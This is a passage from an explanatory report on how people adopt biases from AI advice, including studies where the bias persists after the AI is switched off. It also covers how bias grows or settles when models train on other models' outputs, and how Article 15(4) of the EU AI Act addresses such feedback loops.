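Participants made these choices with the advice on the screen, unlike the first answers in the face experiment. The choices show that people follow biased advice, but not whether any change in their bias would last without it.

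### Emotion scores on a video

In an earlier study of AI emotion judgements, *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022), Futami, Yanase and colleagues showed Japanese students 30-second videos of one person and asked them to rate the person's emotion, facial expression, and words and actions. The students then watched the same video with a running emotion score beside it, from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). They knew that an AI had produced the scores, but not that the researchers had shifted them up or down.

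In the first video, a politician angrily criticised an opponent. Some of the 44 students saw scores of 0 to 10, and the others saw scores of 40 to 60. In the second, a runner talked happily about a race, and 36 students saw scores of either 40 to 60 or 90 to 100. For both videos, the group shown lower scores rated the person more negatively after the second viewing. However, of the four groups, only the one shown low scores for the happy runner changed significantly from its own first ratings.

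A third test used a job interviewer with a neutral expression. All 17 students saw high scores, and their ratings rose. No group watched the video twice without scores, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from seeing the interviewer a second time.

The evidence is also weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Each of the 44 students gave six ratings, but the analysis of the politician's video appears to treat all 264 as independent. Futami and colleagues describe the influence as unconscious, but they did not test this, and students could have deliberately moved their ratings towards a score they took to be expert. The study makes it plausible that biased emotion software changes how people see each other, but a larger experiment is needed to show by how much.

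### After the AI is switched off

In the face experiment, people kept seeing the network's answers until the end. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep an AI's bias after its advice stops. They invented a medical task in which participants examined tissue samples made of dark and light cells. Under the simple rule used for half of the participants, a majority of dark cells meant that the patient had the disease. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

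In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who received the AI's advice misclassified 2.2 of the ten samples with this mixture, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. In later experiments, the AI's advice stopped partway through, and participants kept making the AI's characteristic mistake.

Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the test with warnings in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. The last experiment had 243 participants and included a group that never received advice. The table gives the error rates for the mixture that the AI always got wrong, which was now 60% dark and 40% light.

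| Group | First phase, AI on for the first two groups | Second phase, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 32% | 15% |
| No AI, same warning | 4% | 6% |

After the AI was removed, people who had used it without a warning still made four times as many of these errors as the control group. They also tended to extend its mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer.

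It is less clear that the warning helped. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other in the second phase, and that comparison is the test of the warning. Vicente and Matute point out that only the unwarned group differed significantly from the control group. The second experiment, with 198 people, gives the warning more support. After the AI was off, warned participants made about half as many of these errors as unwarned ones (roughly 14% against 28%).

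More than 80% of the participants who used the AI in the last experiment said they noticed mistakes in its advice. On average, they estimated that about 20% of the advice was wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. As a group, they knew roughly how often the AI was wrong and still adopted its error. These are averages, though, so some participants may have noticed the error and resisted it while others did neither.

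All of this happened within one session of about 13 minutes, so the results show that the influence lasts for minutes. The dots experiment suggests it can also fade quickly. For two-thirds of the participants, the noisy algorithm came directly after the biased one, yet people's bias with the noisy algorithm was not significantly above baseline. They knew they had moved to a new algorithm, which may have helped them discard what they had learned from the old one. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested people again days or weeks later.

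### Trusting a seemingly better judge

Adopting an AI's bias can be reasonable. Glickman and Sharot told participants that the AI had been trained for the task, and gave them no correct answers to check it against. The AI was also slightly more accurate than people. Someone who believes that the AI is a better judge than they are, and that it calls 65% of arrays "more sad", has reason to conclude that most arrays are sad and that their own standard is off.

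But the AI was right more often when it answered "more happy" (73% of the time) than when it answered "more sad" (62%), according to the error counts from its test on 300 arrays. A person who knew this would give more weight to "more happy" answers, which would work against the bias. The participants had no way of finding this out, so their mistake came from missing information and not necessarily from poor reasoning.

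Reasonable trust explains the tissue sample results less well. Participants knew the rule, could see the cells, and made very few errors when they worked alone. Many still deferred to the AI, though they had little to gain from it. Following advice also saves effort, which may matter more to people in a short paid study than to someone responsible for a patient.

Paying people for accuracy does not necessarily solve this. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the ones they rejected. Those who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier found more of the errors than those who favoured it. The study could not assign attitudes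 at random, so the sceptics may simply have been more careful people.

These findings come mainly from students and paid online participants who had little at stake and no professional training in the task. Professionals may be harder to influence because they have more experience and sometimes learn how their cases turned out, but they may also use the same system every day for years. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The clinicians seem to have intuitively worked out the model's criteria and begun to apply them. A case study cannot establish that the model caused the change, but hospitals could test for such an effect by having clinicians judge a set of cases without the AI, both before it is introduced and several months later.

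## When model outputs become the next model's inputs

Models increasingly learn from labels, pictures and text that other models produced. If each model exaggerates a skew a little and the next one learns from the result, a small bias could become a large one. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each round of such a loop compounds the one before. Experiments show that a bias can grow this way, but also that it can level off or shrink.

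### A skew over four rounds

Suppose a classifier has evidence as weak as in the face experiment, so that it would be right 63% of the time if both answers were equally common. Its expected share of "more sad" arrays is 53%. With hard decisions, it would answer "more sad" for 58% of arrays, according to the formula from Leino and colleagues. The developer then uses 58% as the expected share for a new batch of similar arrays, and updates it the same way each round. The table compares this classifier's share of "more sad" answers with that of a classifier that samples its answers.

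| Round | Hard decisions | Sampling, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting expectation | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 58% | 53% |
| 2 | 68% | 53% |
| 3 | 86% | 53% |
| 4 | over 99% | 53% |

The arrays and the evidence stay the same in every round. With hard decisions, each count raises the expected share, so an array needs stronger signs of happiness to be called happy in the next round. With sampling, the share still varies by chance from batch to batch and can drift over many rounds, but it is as likely to drift down as up.

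A network retrained on the labels themselves would stay at 58% if it learned the rule behind them perfectly, because hard decisions always give the same picture the same label. Any further growth would have to come from imperfect learning.

### Mixing human and model labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied retraining with an image-tagging model in mind. Some people post pictures with the model's tags and others write their own, and the developer later collects both kinds to train an update. The researchers simulated this as follows:

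1. Train a model on examples that people labelled.
2. Collect new examples. People label m of them, and the current model labels the other k.
3. Add these to the dataset and train a new model on everything.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

A training method is calibrated, in their sense, if its models return labels with the same average bias as the labels they learned from. The calibration error, δ, is the most by which the two can differ. If δ does not grow as the dataset grows, then however many rounds there are:

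Amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

To see why, let a be the bias that the models have added to the original human labels. In the long run, models supply a share k / (m + k) of the dataset, so the dataset's added bias is a × k / (m + k). The next model can add at most δ to that. Growth stops when a = a × k / (m + k) + δ, and solving for a gives the limit. If δ is 1 point, amplification can't exceed 2 points when models label half of the new examples, or 5 points when they label 80%, but it has no limit when there are no new human labels.

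The calculation assumes that people keep labelling as they did at the start. Participants in the face experiment drifted towards the network's bias after seeing its answers, and labels from people influenced this way would do less to limit the growth of bias in the feedback loop.

### Dogs, gender and quotation marks

In Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs. The dataset started with 50,000 pictures and grew by 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when they labelled half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. The extra data also helped limit the bias. When the researchers trained each model on a random 50,000 of the available pictures instead, amplification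 was greater and closer to the theoretical limit.

These models made hard decisions, yet the loop was stable. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the effect Nakkiran and Bansal had described, in which a network that fits all its training labels behaves as if it were sampling.

The second experiment used the activity pictures in imSitu and was much less stable. In activities where 60% to 80% of the people were women, the average was 70%, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as women before any feedback. With an error of 20 points, the theoretical limit is above 100% and therefore useless. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women was 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied half. The feedback loop therefore added only 5 to 7 points, although there was little room left for growth. In activities with mostly men, the share labelled as men rose.

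The third experiment compared hard decisions with sampling more directly. GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences for 13 rounds and wrote 80% of the new training examples. It either picked each word at random from the likely ones (nucleus sampling) or looked for the most probable continuation as a whole (beam search). The researchers used the number of quotation marks per completion as a sign of repetitive text. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the calculated limit, which is possible because the researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone.

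Feedback can also strengthen dampening. In the original text, 23% of completions were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first models' completions. With further feedback, the rate stayed at 14.5% under sampling but fell to 11.5% under beam search.

To test their explanation, Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 for five times as long, so it fitted its training text much more closely. With beam search, the final average number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. This supports the idea that sampling-like behaviour stabilises a feedback loop, but the longer training is a poor remedy because it made the model far worse at predicting new text.

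### Passing faces between two models

A loop can also run without retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave photographs of people to the model LLaVA, which described each person's emotion in up to 60 words. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then made a new picture from each description. The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, so the generator had to supply one.

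The researchers then had LLaVA choose an emotion for each original and new picture, and counted how often its choice matched the original label. They used RAF-DB, which has close-up faces, and PHASE, which shows people in everyday scenes. The gap in the table is women's match rate minus men's, in percentage points.

| Pictures | Women, before → after | Men, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
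| Happiness, PHASE | 87.6% → 81.2% | 76.6% → 76.4% | 10.96 → 4.88 |
| Happiness, RAF-DB | 84.7% → 53.4% | 82.7% → 46.8% | 1.94 → 6.53 |
| Anger, PHASE | 31.4% → 36.0% | 39.6% → 37.9% | −8.18 → −1.89 |
| Anger, RAF-DB | 60.9% → 63.6% | 67.8% → 71.0% | −6.90 → −7.41 |

For happiness, the gender gap shrank on PHASE and grew on RAF-DB, although the models were the same. Bias therefore does not always grow when one model's output becomes another's input. The gap on PHASE shrank because the success rate for women fell, so neither gender did better. On RAF-DB, the success rate fell sharply for both genders.

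The decrease on PHASE is better established than the increase on RAF-DB. Only 252 of the new happy faces from RAF-DB appeared male, so by a rough calculation the 4.6-point increase has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 6.1-point decrease on PHASE has a margin of about 3 points. Dogan and colleagues tested for overall effects of gender and of the loop, and neither was significant for anger. They did not test whether the gap changed.

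The share of women changed more consistently. Among happy faces from RAF-DB, it rose from 59% to 92%. For PHASE, the paper's text gives the same percentages, but its counts imply a rise from about 50% to 77%. Among angry faces, the counts imply a rise from 34% to 84% on RAF-DB and from 14% to 57% on PHASE, which reverses the original male majorities. This looks more like a general tendency of the models towards women in any picture of an emotion than amplification of the input's skew. LLaVA also judged the gender of the people in the new pictures, so its mistakes may account for some of the change.

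These results come from a single pass through the loop. In preliminary tests, further passes changed the pictures and descriptions very little, which suggests that the loop settles quickly.

### Training on synthetic text

If a model has its own level of bias, repeated use may pull the data towards that level, whether the data started above or below it. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) found signs of this. They had a small language model, Gemma 2, write new instructions based on earlier ones for three rounds, without retraining it. They counted an instruction as biased if its meaning was much closer to typically male instructions than to typically female ones, or the reverse. The share of biased instructions rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the least biased of three starting sets, and fell from 18.0% to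 13.4% and from 27.3% to 20.3% in the other two.

Kattamuri and colleagues call this an equilibrium, but three rounds are too few to show where the shares would settle. Their other measure was the share of gendered instructions that paired a pronoun with a stereotypical job. It rose from 20.0% to 34.2% in the first set and from 46.7% to 57.9% in the second, and stayed at about 54% in the third. These shares could also be moving towards a common level, but a much higher one.

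In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a version of Qwen with about half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies. They then had the model write its own endings to those biographies and trained it further on the results, for five rounds. After each round, they tested how well it identified people's professions from other human-written biographies and scored how much its success differed between women and men. The score rose from 13.18 to 19.38, with a peak of 20.37 in the fourth round.

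The score grew less steadily in other versions of the experiment. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score reached 18.82 in the second round but had fallen back to 13.45 by the fifth, while accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. In another version, the model again completed real biographies, but each round of training restarted from an earlier model instead of continuing from the latest. The score jumped to 17.51 in the first round, fell to 14.15 in the third and ended at 17.92.

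Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general ability declines. The first round of the main experiment supports this, since the bias score rose by almost 3 points while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. But by the fifth round, the MMLU score had fallen from 42% to 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the later increases in bias came alongside a general decline. The model got steadily better at predicting its training text, but that text was its own writing and probably became easier to predict.

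*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) found less cause for concern in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to assume that it does when the sentences share words, although "the cat chased the dog" does not follow from "the dog chased the cat". The synthetic data amplified this misleading link, with shared words more common and more strongly linked to the answer "follows" than in the original data. Even so, training on the synthetic data improved general performance almost as much as training on the original data did, though the gap was larger on sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut. The study concludes that training on unfiltered synthetic data may reinforce the bias but probably won't cause serious problems. It tested a shortcut in reasoning, so it provides little evidence about gender or emotion.

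### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses such loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Providers must develop these systems in a way that eliminates, or reduces as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain.

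This requirement does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

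Article 15(4) may not reach every loop of the kind Taori and Hashimoto simulated. A developer who trains each new version from scratch, on web data that includes the old version's outputs, could argue that no released system continues to learn. The article also sets no numerical limit on amplification. A provider of a covered system could support a claim of compliance by recording what share of new labels comes from people who have not seen the model's answers, and by comparing the bias of each version's outputs with that of its training labels.
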